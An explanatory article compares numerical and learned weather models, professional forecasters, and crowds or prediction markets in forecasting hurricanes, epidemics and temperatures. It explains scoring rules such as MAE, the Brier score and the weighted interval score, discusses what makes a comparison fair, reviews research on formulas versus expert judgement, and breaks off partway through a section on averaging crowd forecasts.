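# Models, experts and crowds in forecasting fast-moving hazards

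## The kinds of forecast and how they are scored

Forecasts of fast-moving hazards, which develop over hours to weeks, come from three sources. Computer models calculate what will happen from current measurements. Professional forecasters issue warnings for a public agency. Crowds are either volunteers whose estimates a researcher averages or traders on an exchange where a contract pays out if an event happens. These sources often disagree, and researchers score them against what later happened to learn which one to trust under what conditions.

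Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 and Cuba early the next morning, is an example of the disagreement. *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa's historic landfall* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that five days before the storm reached Jamaica, the company's weather model gave an 80 percent chance of landfall there at Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. Older models had alternated between a weak strike on Haiti and a strengthening storm bound for Jamaica. The developer's account picks out the model's best moment, and its record that week was more mixed. The National Hurricane Center, the US agency that issues the official forecast, publishes a discussion of its reasoning with each one. In one discussion, the average of the DeepMind runs agreed with the GFS, the main US physics-based model, on a turn to the northeast,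 and many of the runs hit Hispaniola. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had Melissa drifting slowly north-northwest. The forecaster drew the official track just east of the ECMWF average. A later discussion noted that the DeepMind average had jumped to the opposite side of the range of model tracks, and the center moved its own track only slightly.

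As Melissa neared Cuba, traders on the betting market ForecastEx put the chance of a major hurricane (Category 3 or above) landing within 50 miles of Cuba in 2025 at about 75 percent. Interactive Brokers, which offers the market, pointed out that DeepMind's runs gave Melissa about a 90 percent chance of being that strong at landfall.

### What each forecast rests on

A mechanistic model computes the future from equations for how the system works. The GFS starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations of air motion forward, which needs a supercomputer. Epidemiologists do something similar with infections. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) ran one such model every week for *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. In it, new infections equal a weighted sum of past infections multiplied by the reproduction number,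 the average number of people each infected person infects. The model then spreads the infections over the usual delays before a positive test or a death enters the official count. The team calls the model semi-mechanistic. The model estimates the reproduction number from data and then holds it constant, so a lockdown announced yesterday does not affect the forecast until it shows up in the counts.

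A statistical model is fitted to past data and has no equations for the cause. CLIPER5, a very simple one, projects a hurricane's path from its present motion and how earlier storms moved, with no information about the surrounding atmosphere. Learned models are much larger statistical models, usually neural networks. Most learned weather models are trained on reanalysis, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather from observations, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. DeepMind's model was also trained on a specialised record of tropical cyclones, and it can produce 50 alternative runs of the same forecast.

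DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* that an early learned model makes a ten-day global forecast in about a minute on a single graphics processor. It still needs a starting state, which it takes from the analysis that a physics-based system prepares. The two kinds of model therefore share most of their observations but carry them forward differently, so their errors differ and forecasters like to have both.

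Forecasters seldom rely on a single model run. An ensemble is a set of runs or models used together, and a consensus is one forecast that averages several models. The hurricane centre's HCCA consensus also weights the models by their past performance and is designed to correct their biases.

The official forecast is what the agency's staff issue after reading all this output, which they call guidance. Forecasters at the hurricane centre write one every six hours, giving the storm's position and strongest sustained wind at intervals out to five days. They also have satellite images and measurements from aircraft inside the storm, but they rely heavily on the guidance. In another Melissa discussion, the National Hurricane Center placed its forecast track toward the eastern side of the models' tracks because the learned models there had been the best so far that season.

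A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts, either by averaging them or through a market price. Bosse and colleagues averaged forecasts from volunteers, who used a web page showing past counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths to choose a probability distribution for the coming weeks and adjust its middle and width. Thirty-two people took part over 21 weeks, though the typical crowd forecast combined about six people's forecasts.

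Price does the combining in a prediction market, and such markets now cover many hazards. Hiar (2026), in *You can bet on climate disasters. Business is booming*, put the 2025 trade in climate contracts on the exchange Kalshi at 239 million dollars. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, shows how to turn prices into a forecast. Kalshi sells contracts on ranges of tomorrow's high temperature, each of which pays one dollar if the high lands in its range, so a price of 50 cents reads as a 50 percent chance. Multiply each price by the middle of its range and add up:

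$$\mu = \sum_i \pi_i c_i$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the price in dollars and $c_i$ is the middle of range $i$. If the ranges centred on 80.5, 82.5 and 84.5°F trade at 20, 50 and 30 cents, the market's forecast is 82.7°F.

Almost everyone in these comparisons has seen the models' forecasts first. The hurricane forecaster has seen the DeepMind run, and the temperature trader can read the official forecast before placing a bet. Crosier points out that if a price is the best estimate given everything the traders know, and they know every public forecast, then the price's expected squared error cannot exceed that of any public forecast. If a market beats a weather model, that shows at most that its traders added something to the model, perhaps a private calculation or a more recent thermometer reading. When an official forecast is less accurate than its own guidance, the staff would have done better to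 copy the guidance. Neither result shows how well people would forecast without a model.

Bosse and colleagues came closer to that test, since their volunteers worked from past counts without explicitly using a model. But they recruited mostly from a centre for mathematical modelling of disease, so the volunteers presumably had a fair idea of what the models tend to predict.

### Scoring a forecast

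The plainest score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss. For $n$ forecasts $f_i$ and outcomes $y_i$,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - f_i|$$

For a storm's path the miss is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the true one, and for its strength the miss is the difference in wind speed. Temperature studies tend to use the root-mean-square error, which squares the misses before averaging and so punishes large ones harder:

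$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)^2}$$

The choice of error measure can change which forecaster ranks first. If one forecaster misses by 1, 1 and 4 degrees on three days and another misses by 2.2 degrees every day, the first has the better mean absolute error (2.0 against 2.2) but the worse root-mean-square error (2.45 against 2.2).

Neither number tells a reader whether the task was hard. Skill does this by comparing the error with that of a baseline, a simple forecast that any serious method ought to beat:

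$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

Skill is 75 percent when the baseline error $e_b$ is 200 nautical miles and the forecast error $e_f$ is 50. The hurricane centre uses CLIPER5 as its baseline for tracks and a similar model for wind speed.

The adjustment matters in unusual years. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecast Verification Report* that the official Atlantic wind forecasts for 2025 had an average error of 20.4 knots at five days, 50 percent more than the 13.6 knots of the previous five seasons. But the baseline's error nearly doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so skill rose from 32 to 46 percent. The baseline is only a rough gauge of difficulty, though. The centre once found that CLIPER5's errors explained 67 percent of the year-to-year variation in the centre's own track errors at one day, but only 23 percent at five days.

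Many forecasts are probabilities of a yes-or-no event, and for these the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Melissa reached Cuba as a major hurricane, so a 75 percent forecast of that outcome scored 0.0625 and a 90 percent forecast scored 0.01. If the storm had weakened or turned away, those forecasts would have scored 0.5625 and 0.81.

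Epidemic forecasters usually state ranges, such as "an 80 percent chance of between 100 and 200 admissions", and Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out how to score them. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it:

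$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The weighted interval score averages this over $K$ ranges of different widths, together with the miss of the median forecast $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

If a forecast has a median of 150 admissions and the single 80 percent range above ($\alpha = 0.2$), and 150 people are admitted, its interval score is 100 and its weighted score is 6.7. If 230 are admitted, the interval score is 400, which is the range's width of 100 plus ten times the 30 admissions above its upper end, and the weighted score is 53.3. A forecast with the same median but a narrower range of 130 to 170 would have a better weighted score in the first case, 2.7, and a worse one in the second, 69.3.

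The score is also proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they really believe. According to *EpiFlow* (2026), it is the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. Researchers often divide one method's score by another's. Bosse and colleagues report a ratio of 0.89 for their crowd's forecasts of cases two weeks ahead, so the crowd's score was 11 percent lower than the comparison ensemble's.

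Two proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 with a tighter one centred on 80, and suppose that the true count is 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the exact outcome, so it ranks the first higher, because its longer tail gave 190 slightly more probability. The weighted interval score ranks the second higher because it came nearer to 190. The second would surely be more useful to a hospital planning its beds, because its pessimistic scenario was 128 beds, against 118 for the first.

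Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) opens with the example of contracts that trade at 62 cents, which should pay out about 62 percent of the time. In the study's 353 million trades, calibration varies with the subject. Prices are too close to 50 percent in political markets and too far from it in short-range weather markets. For ranges, the equivalent check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the range, which should be half for 50 percent ranges.

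A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. If it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster who says "50 percent" on half the days and "10 percent" on the rest, and whose forecasts match how often it rains in each group, is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score of 0.17.

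None of these scores measures how much a forecast changes from one issue to the next, which matters to people who plan evacuations. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) describes Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's model had the lowest track error overall, but its forecasts swung about before settling, while the official track moved steadily east. The hurricane centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady.

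### What makes a comparison fair

Forecasts should be compared on the same cases. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025, so Cangialosi and colleagues excluded those storms for every forecast when they ranked the models. The official forecast's five-day track error was 168.5 nautical miles on the shared cases, compared with 162.0 on the full set.

Missing forecasts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A model that loses track of a weakening storm forecasts no position, so no error is counted. DeMaria and colleagues therefore report how often each model still tracked a storm when a real one existed. They also discarded three runs with winds above 500 knots from the oldest learned model they tested, because any forecaster would have ignored them. That seems reasonable, but it removes the model's worst failures from its record.

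Issue time is harder to get right. The hurricane centre's midday forecast starts from conditions at 12:00 Greenwich time and is published at 15:00. The GFS run from the same conditions finishes at about 16:00, too late for the forecaster to use. The centre therefore takes the 06:00 run, shifts it so that its six-hour position matches the storm's actual position at 12:00, and scores this "early" version. It treats learned models the same way, despite their speed, because they can't start until the GFS or ECMWF analysis is ready.

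The 2025 Atlantic figures suggest that a six-hour shift can change which forecast ranks first. The early DeepMind forecast missed by 111.7 nautical miles at four days and 173.1 at five, so its error grew by about 2.5 nautical miles per hour of lead time, or roughly 15 over six hours. The official forecast beat it by 4.6 nautical miles at five days, so scoring the late run without the shift would probably have put the model first.

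Market prices raise the same difficulty because they move all day. Crosier compares the market with the newest public bulletin at the same hour. At the end of the first hour of trading, the market's error was 2.44°F, while the National Blend of Models, the best public product, had an error of 2.70°F. That early price was less accurate than the Blend's final bulletin the next morning, which had an error of 2.12°F.

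A fair test also uses only the data that people had at the time. After each season the hurricane centre reconstructs every storm's path and strength into a "best track", and health agencies revise their counts. A model that starts from corrected records has information that forecasters lacked. The models in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) started from best-track wind speeds, yet at 24 hours their average error was 8.97 knots, against 7.69 for the official forecasts. Without that advantage, the gap would if anything be wider. The best track is itself a smoothed judgement by the agency whose forecasts are scored against it, and this problem has no easy solution. Bosse and colleagues asked their volunteers to use nothing published after Monday night, but entries stayed open until Tuesday noon, so the rule depended on the volunteers' honesty.

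Short-term hazards fail the last requirement, enough independent events, more often than any other. Forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart share most of their errors. DeMaria and colleagues treat any two forecasts made less than 18 hours apart as correlated and reduce their sample size accordingly. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) has the same problem with elections, because a contest scored on a hundred days still counts as only one independent event.

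The five-day Atlantic comparison for 2025 rests on 59 forecasts from at most eleven named storms. The official forecast's average advantage of 4.6 miles adds up to 271 miles over those 59 forecasts. One or two bad forecasts could account for that total, and Cangialosi and colleagues note that a few very large misses do inflate the averages. In the eastern Pacific that year, the DeepMind model did better over 49 forecasts, with an average error of 87.3 miles against 111.9 for the official forecast. Another season of data may not help much, since the 2026 Atlantic season produced ten named storms and a single hurricane, as Commander (2026) reported in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*.

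A single storm is even weaker evidence of which forecaster is better. On the figures that Interactive Brokers gave for Melissa, DeepMind's 90 percent was closer to the outcome than the market's 75. Yet Brown (2025), in *ForecastEx Odds of a Major Hurricane Landfall Compared to Weather Models*, on the same broker's site, judged the market the better guide from the afternoon of 26 October onward. The ranking depended on the hour of the comparison, or on which of the model's probabilities was used. Suppose the true chance of a major landfall had been 80 percent. Over many such storms, a forecast of 75 percent would earn a better average Brier score than one of 90 percent (0.1625 against 0.17, where lower is better), but the 90 percent forecast would score better on about four storms in five.

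## The case for trusting models over judgement

The main evidence for trusting models comes from psychologists, who have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1920s. A model uses all of its inputs and applies the same rule to every case, whereas a person who sees the same facts on two different days may weigh them differently. Statisticians can measure a model's errors over thousands of past forecasts and correct those that repeat. A regression or a learned model can also produce a forecast within minutes of receiving its inputs, which matters when a hazard develops in hours.

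### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the early studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Each study compared predictions based on a professional's judgement with predictions from an equation or a table. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he selected them. In all but one, the equation or table was about as accurate as the professional or more accurate, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

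In one of these studies, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 college freshmen by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation fitted to earlier students. Counsellors had the same two numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form about the student and an interview. For men, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.35 with the actual grades and the equation's 0.45. For women, the correlations were 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation. With only 73 men, the gap for men could be due to chance, and Meehl saw no significant difference, but the interview and extra tests gave the counsellors no measurable advantage over the equation.

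Another study in the book is closer to weather forecasting, where forecasters read the guidance before deciding. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen. Eleven did worse than the equation, and the other three beat it by margins too small to be statistically significant. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the equation, although that result was only borderline significant.

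Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reported a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement in areas including medical diagnosis, parole, job training and bankruptcy. They left out any study in which the two methods made predictions about different people. They counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least about as large as 60 percent correct against 50. The formulas were more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that the formulas' average advantage was about 10 percent.

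Many of the comparisons were ties, so the fairest summary is that the formula seldom loses. But in most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, so a tie is a poor result for them. Their experience and training made little difference. The eight studies that the experts won had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed these wins to chance and the experts' extra information. Nearly all this evidence concerns individuals or small committees, so it has little bearing on crowds.

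A formula can predict better than experts even when its weights have not been fitted to data. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of students' colleges to predict how professors would later rate 111 graduate students. A regression on those inputs correlated 0.38 with the ratings of students outside the fitting sample. Putting the three inputs on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the professors' ratings, though he could make that comparison for only 23 students.

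Dawes also collected studies in which researchers fitted an equation to a judge's own predictions and then replaced the judge with the equation. In all five studies he tabulated, the equation was more accurate than the judge, on average. When 80 students at Illinois predicted other students' grades, for example, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while the equations fitted to those predictions averaged 0.50. Such an equation keeps the judge's habits but removes the inconsistency, so inconsistency must have made the judges much less accurate. The particular weights the judges used hardly mattered, since random weights with the right signs did as well (0.51) and equal weights did better (0.60).

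Experts are still needed to choose the inputs and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In another study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

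Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) extended the comparison to world politics. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining, keeping or losing strength at the next election, and the experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. They were often only slightly better than chance and usually did worse than rules that predicted the recent past would continue. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that statistical models predicting a series from its own earlier values beat the experts by a much wider margin.

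Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) objected that the sample suffers from severe selection. The objection has some force, since a study of questions that divide experts cannot show how much they know about other questions. Tetlock's result also does not justify relying on extrapolation for fast-moving hazards. Political experts lost to simple extrapolation rules in a field where nobody has equations for what happens next. In hurricane track forecasting, a rule of that kind, CLIPER5, serves only as the baseline.

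### Why the atmosphere suits a model

Weather forecasters do have equations. Newton's second law, written for a parcel of air, gives the change in its velocity $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\frac{D\mathbf{v}}{Dt} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p - 2\boldsymbol{\Omega}\times\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{F}$$

The terms on the right are the push from high pressure $p$ towards low (divided by the air's density $\rho$), the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation $\boldsymbol{\Omega}$, gravity and friction. Further equations describe how mass, heat and water vapour change. A computer divides the atmosphere into cells, calculates how each changes over a few minutes, updates them all and repeats. At five minutes a step, a five-day forecast takes 1,440 steps. Many clouds and hills are smaller than a cell, so modellers approximate their effects, which introduces errors that tend to recur in the same places.

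The computation also needs a starting state, and here the atmosphere has an advantage over an election, because thousands of instruments measure it all day. Every six hours or so a global system compares its own latest short forecast with the new observations and blends the two according to how far each usually errs. For a single temperature the blend is

$$x_a = x_f + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_o^2}\,(y - x_f)$$

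where $x_f$ is the forecast, $y$ the observation, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$ their typical errors. If the forecast is 20°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree reads 22°C, the blend is 21.6°C. Its typical error is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than either source's. The model therefore never drifts far from reality before fresh measurements pull it back.

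Whatever error remains at the start then grows. Small errors in the large-scale flow multiply by a roughly constant factor each day, so that

$$e(t) = e_0\,2^{t/d}$$

with $d$ the doubling time. If $d$ is two days, an error is 32 times larger after ten days, and halving the starting error buys only two more days of equally good forecasts. This is why better instruments extend the useful lead time slowly, and why forecasts of day-to-day weather fade out at around two weeks. Errors in a thunderstorm grow far faster, so its limit is a matter of hours. A human forecaster who works from the same observations faces the same limits.

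### Correcting a model's local errors

Repeated errors are the easiest to remove. Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry, two meteorologists at the National Weather Service, introduced model output statistics, or MOS, in 1972, as Mount Washington Observatory's *KMWN MOS Verification* (2024) recounts. The method takes several years of a model's past forecasts and fits a regression from them to what a particular weather station then recorded:

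$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $\hat{y}$ might be tomorrow's low at one airport, and the $x$'s the model's forecasts of variables such as temperature, wind and humidity for that place and time. Suppose the airport lies in a valley that the model's grid smooths away. On clear, calm nights, cold air pools there and the model's forecast is too warm, but the regression can use the wind and humidity terms to learn when to subtract a few degrees. Glahn (2006) notes that equations fitted to a single site usually give the best results for that site, because they account for the local climate.

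The regression also adjusts for how far the model deserves trust at each lead time. With one input it reduces to

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + r\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}\,(x-\bar{x})$$

where the bars mark averages, the $\sigma$'s measure spread and $r$ is the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes. Take a station whose usual high is 60°F and a model that forecasts 80°F, with equal averages and spreads. If $r$ is 0.9 the corrected forecast is 78°F. At a longer lead time, with $r$ down to 0.5, it is 70°F. Pulling forecasts towards the usual value keeps squared errors low over the years, but it also means that MOS will tend to undershoot a record heatwave.

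The Weather Service scored its own staff against this guidance for decades. Hollenbaugh, Maglaras and Schwartz wrote the thirteenth report in one such series, on the winter of 1981–82. For a later and more demanding contest, Baars, Mass and Albright (2004), in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, set the official forecasts for 30 US cities against MOS from four models and against the plain average of the four. Their data ran from July to early November 2003. Every city had a forecast office, so the staff were on home ground. The average errors, in degrees Fahrenheit, were:

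| Forecast | Official | Average of four MOS | MOS from the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, day 1 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.39 |
| Low, day 2 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| High, day 2 | 2.51 | 2.52 | 2.95 |
| Low, day 3 | 2.60 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| All | 2.35 | 2.29 | 2.56 |

The staff clearly beat the best single model on the highs, but the average of four matched or beat them on everything except the first day's high. The average also had a lower Brier score for rain, 0.090 against 0.094. These margins are small and come from four months of mostly mild weather. The result still counts against the forecasters because they could read the MOS forecasts before issuing their own. Their biases rose and fell with those of the averaged MOS, which suggests that they relied heavily on the guidance.

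Baars and Mass then ran the comparison at 29 sites for a full year, to August 2004. The averaged MOS, now from three models, again equalled or beat the staff at nearly all sites, and weighting the models by past performance improved it further. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (2005) also reports that the staff compared best with MOS on the first day and during spells when temperatures were far from normal. Shrinkage towards the usual value would produce the second result, since a regression underestimates how far temperatures depart from normal in an unusual spell.

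*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) scored the centre's forecasts of where at least an inch of rain would fall in a day. It used the threat score, which is the number of correct forecasts of heavy rain divided by the number of cases in which heavy rain was forecast, observed or both. For the first day ahead, the centre's staff scored 20 to 40 percent better than the two main US models over two decades, and 5 to 15 percent better than the ECMWF model from 2008 to 2012. At its past rate of improvement, the GFS, one of the two US models, would have needed about 13 years to catch up with the staff.

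Averaging models and correcting their biases closed that gap much sooner. In 2012 the staff's scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of an automatic product that did both, and that product was ready an hour before the official forecast. The staff beat MOS from the GFS on high temperatures three to seven days ahead, but they did not beat the best corrected ensemble. These scores predate learned weather models, which have since changed the comparison, most visibly for hurricanes.

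### Broken legs

Meehl favoured models over judgement, but he also supplied the best-known objection to relying on them. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would rightly reject the equation's answer. Experienced forecasters can all recall similar cases, in which a fact missing from the model settled the matter.

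Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. For a yes-or-no prediction, let $q$ be the share of cases in which the expert overrides the formula and $p$ the share of those overrides that turn out right. Wherever the two agree they have the same hit rate, so the whole difference between them comes from the overrides:

$$H_{\text{expert}} - H_{\text{formula}} = q\,(2p-1)$$

An expert who overrides a formula's yes-or-no forecast in 20 cases out of 100 and is right in 9 of them ends up with two fewer correct forecasts than the formula. So if experts do no better than the formula overall, their overrides are right at most half the time. Experts see too many exceptions to the formula, and they remember the ones that turned out to be real.

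The professor's case is persuasive because anyone can see the cast, and a person in a hip cast almost certainly does not go out. A parole board's hunch about a prisoner's attitude is harder to verify and a much less certain guide to what the prisoner will do. Grove and Meehl concede that experts also disagree with a formula just by weighing the same facts inconsistently, and that these disagreements could make it hard to detect a smaller number of deliberate overrides that improve on its predictions. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement, and they advised experts to override rarely and only on clear grounds.

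Weather records come closer to a test. Novak and colleagues found that forecasters generally improved on MOS by a large margin when they changed its temperature by 8°F or more, as one would expect if they make changes that large only for strong reasons. For instance, a forecaster may see fresh snow that is missing from the model's starting state, and snow cover reliably holds down the afternoon high. This advantage doesn't last, because the next analysis may well include the snow. That would help explain why forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day.

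Forecasters can also add knowledge of this kind to the formula. At Mount Washington Observatory, whose staff forecast for the summits of New Hampshire's White Mountains, researchers looked for the weather patterns behind the worst MOS misses. They found several, and meant the results as guidelines to shorten the years it takes new forecasters to learn when to rely on each version of MOS. A pattern that can be written as a guideline can usually be added to a regression. Facts that occur too rarely for a regression to estimate their effects will be left out, and Grove and Meehl allow that many different facts of this sort could together affect a sizable share of cases.

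## The case for trusting forecasters and crowds

The case for human judgement also starts from Meehl's broken leg, because a forecaster can read the formula's answer and then add a fact that the formula lacks. Supporters of judgement further claim that averaging many people's forecasts partly cancels their errors, and that people who make the same kind of forecast every day become good at it.

### Starting from the model

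Traders and forecasters start from the public models. Let $T$ be the outcome, $\mathcal{I}$ everything the traders know, and $F$ a public forecast that they have read. Their best possible forecast is the conditional mean $\mu = E[T\mid\mathcal{I}]$, the average outcome over all the days on which they would know the same things. Crosier's point that such a forecast should do at least as well as any public one then becomes an inequality:

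$$E[(T-\mu)^2] \le E[(T-F)^2]$$

To see why it holds, split the public forecast's miss into two parts, $T-F = (T-\mu) + (\mu-F)$. The traders know both $\mu$ and $F$ in advance. If the gap between them helped to predict the remaining miss, $T-\mu$, the traders would already have used it to improve $\mu$. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated, and their average squares add:

$$E[(T-F)^2] = E[(T-\mu)^2] + E[(\mu-F)^2]$$

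The last term cannot be negative, and it measures how much the traders' extra information improves the forecast. If a model's root-mean-square error is 3 degrees and the market typically differs from it by 1 degree, the market's error is $\sqrt{9-1}$, or about 2.83 degrees, 6 percent lower than the model's. Traders who know nothing beyond the model can match its error by repeating its forecast.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave a reason to expect that traders do know something more. Hayek, an economist who opposed central planning, argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". Such knowledge is scattered among many people and cannot reach a central office as statistics, but prices can transmit it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone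 has found a new use for the metal. In the same way, a trader who notices an early sea breeze at the airport can push down the price of a contract that pays out if the afternoon is hot, and everyone who reads the price benefits.

Hayek conceded that a well-chosen group of experts may hold the best scientific knowledge. This concession matters a lot for weather, because the models already include the equations and receive constant measurements. Traders will probably improve forecasts most where the models lack local facts.

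The inequality also assumes that the price is the conditional mean. This requires traders to follow the news, have enough money at stake to act on it and not err consistently in one direction. Few traders meet these conditions. Pew Research Center (2026) analysed 11,989 accounts on the exchange Polymarket over six weeks and found that 24 percent had placed fewer than ten trades. The average trader spent a little over 600 dollars.

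A market price can be accurate with only a few attentive traders. The Jerusalem Post reports on a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3 percent of traders accounted for most of the movement in prices towards the correct outcome. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of those researchers says that one day before company earnings announcements, markets forecast 78 percent of the outcomes correctly and Wall Street analysts 62 percent. A market price is therefore closer to the view of a small group of specialists than to a poll of the public, and its accuracy depends on whether those specialists take an interest in the event.

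Bias in market prices is a harder objection to dismiss. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found that temperature contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents six hours before the day's peak paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and explains that such errors can persist when few informed traders bet against them. Traders' limited wealth can also make prices react too little to news.

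The traders in a working market cannot all be fully rational. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* cites a theorem by the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, which implies that rational traders who start from the same beliefs would never trade, because each would take the other's willingness to bet as a sign that the bet was a bad one. Informed traders need people who disagree with them, and the price is accurate only if the informed side has enough money to outweigh the rest.

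Even if every assumption held, the argument would not favour people over formulas, because a formula can use all the public forecasts too. With enough past cases to set its weights, a regression that combines them has the same guarantee against each single forecast. Kalshi's temperature market beat the best public forecast by about 10 percent, but beat a weighted mix of public forecasts by only about 3 percent. Professional forecasters also do not always use their access well, as the National Weather Service's scores against averaged MOS showed.

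### Errors that cancel

Averaging asks much less of its participants. They need not be rational or even careful, so long as they miss in different directions. For forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_n$ with average $c$ and a true value $\theta$,

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-c)^2$$

If a crowd's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts. The spread is the average squared distance between each member's forecast and the crowd's. Suppose three people forecast a storm's strongest wind at 80, 100 and 150 knots, and it turns out to be 100. The crowd's forecast is 110, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average 967. The forecasts' squared distances from 110 are 900, 100 and 1,600, which average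 867, and 967 minus 867 is 100.

Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem and applies it to seven published predictions of the 2005 American football draft. The average squared error was 137.3 and the spread was 102.9, so the crowd's error was 34.4, compared with 75 for the best single predictor. Page adds that a crowd will not always beat its best member. It does not in the storm example, because the second forecaster was exactly right.

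*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the identity guarantees only that the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average individual squared error. If the forecasts had been 100, 100 and 160, the crowd's forecast would have been 120, which is worse than two of the three individual forecasts.

Page also concludes that diversity matters as much as individual accuracy, because the two terms have equal weight in the formula. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that they cannot vary independently. The crowd's squared error is never negative, so a large spread requires an average individual error at least as large. If the third forecaster says 180 instead of 150, the spread rises from 867 to 1,867, but the average individual error rises by more, to 2,267, and the crowd's error quadruples to 400. Diversity helps when it comes from different information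 or methods, not from wild guesses.

Errors that everyone shares do not cancel at all. Suppose all three forecasters rely on the same satellite estimate, which is 10 knots too high, and say 90, 110 and 160. The spread is still 867, but the crowd's error is now 400. Page's lecture slides give the expected error for a crowd of any size:

$$E[(c-\theta)^2] = B^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\text{Cov}$$

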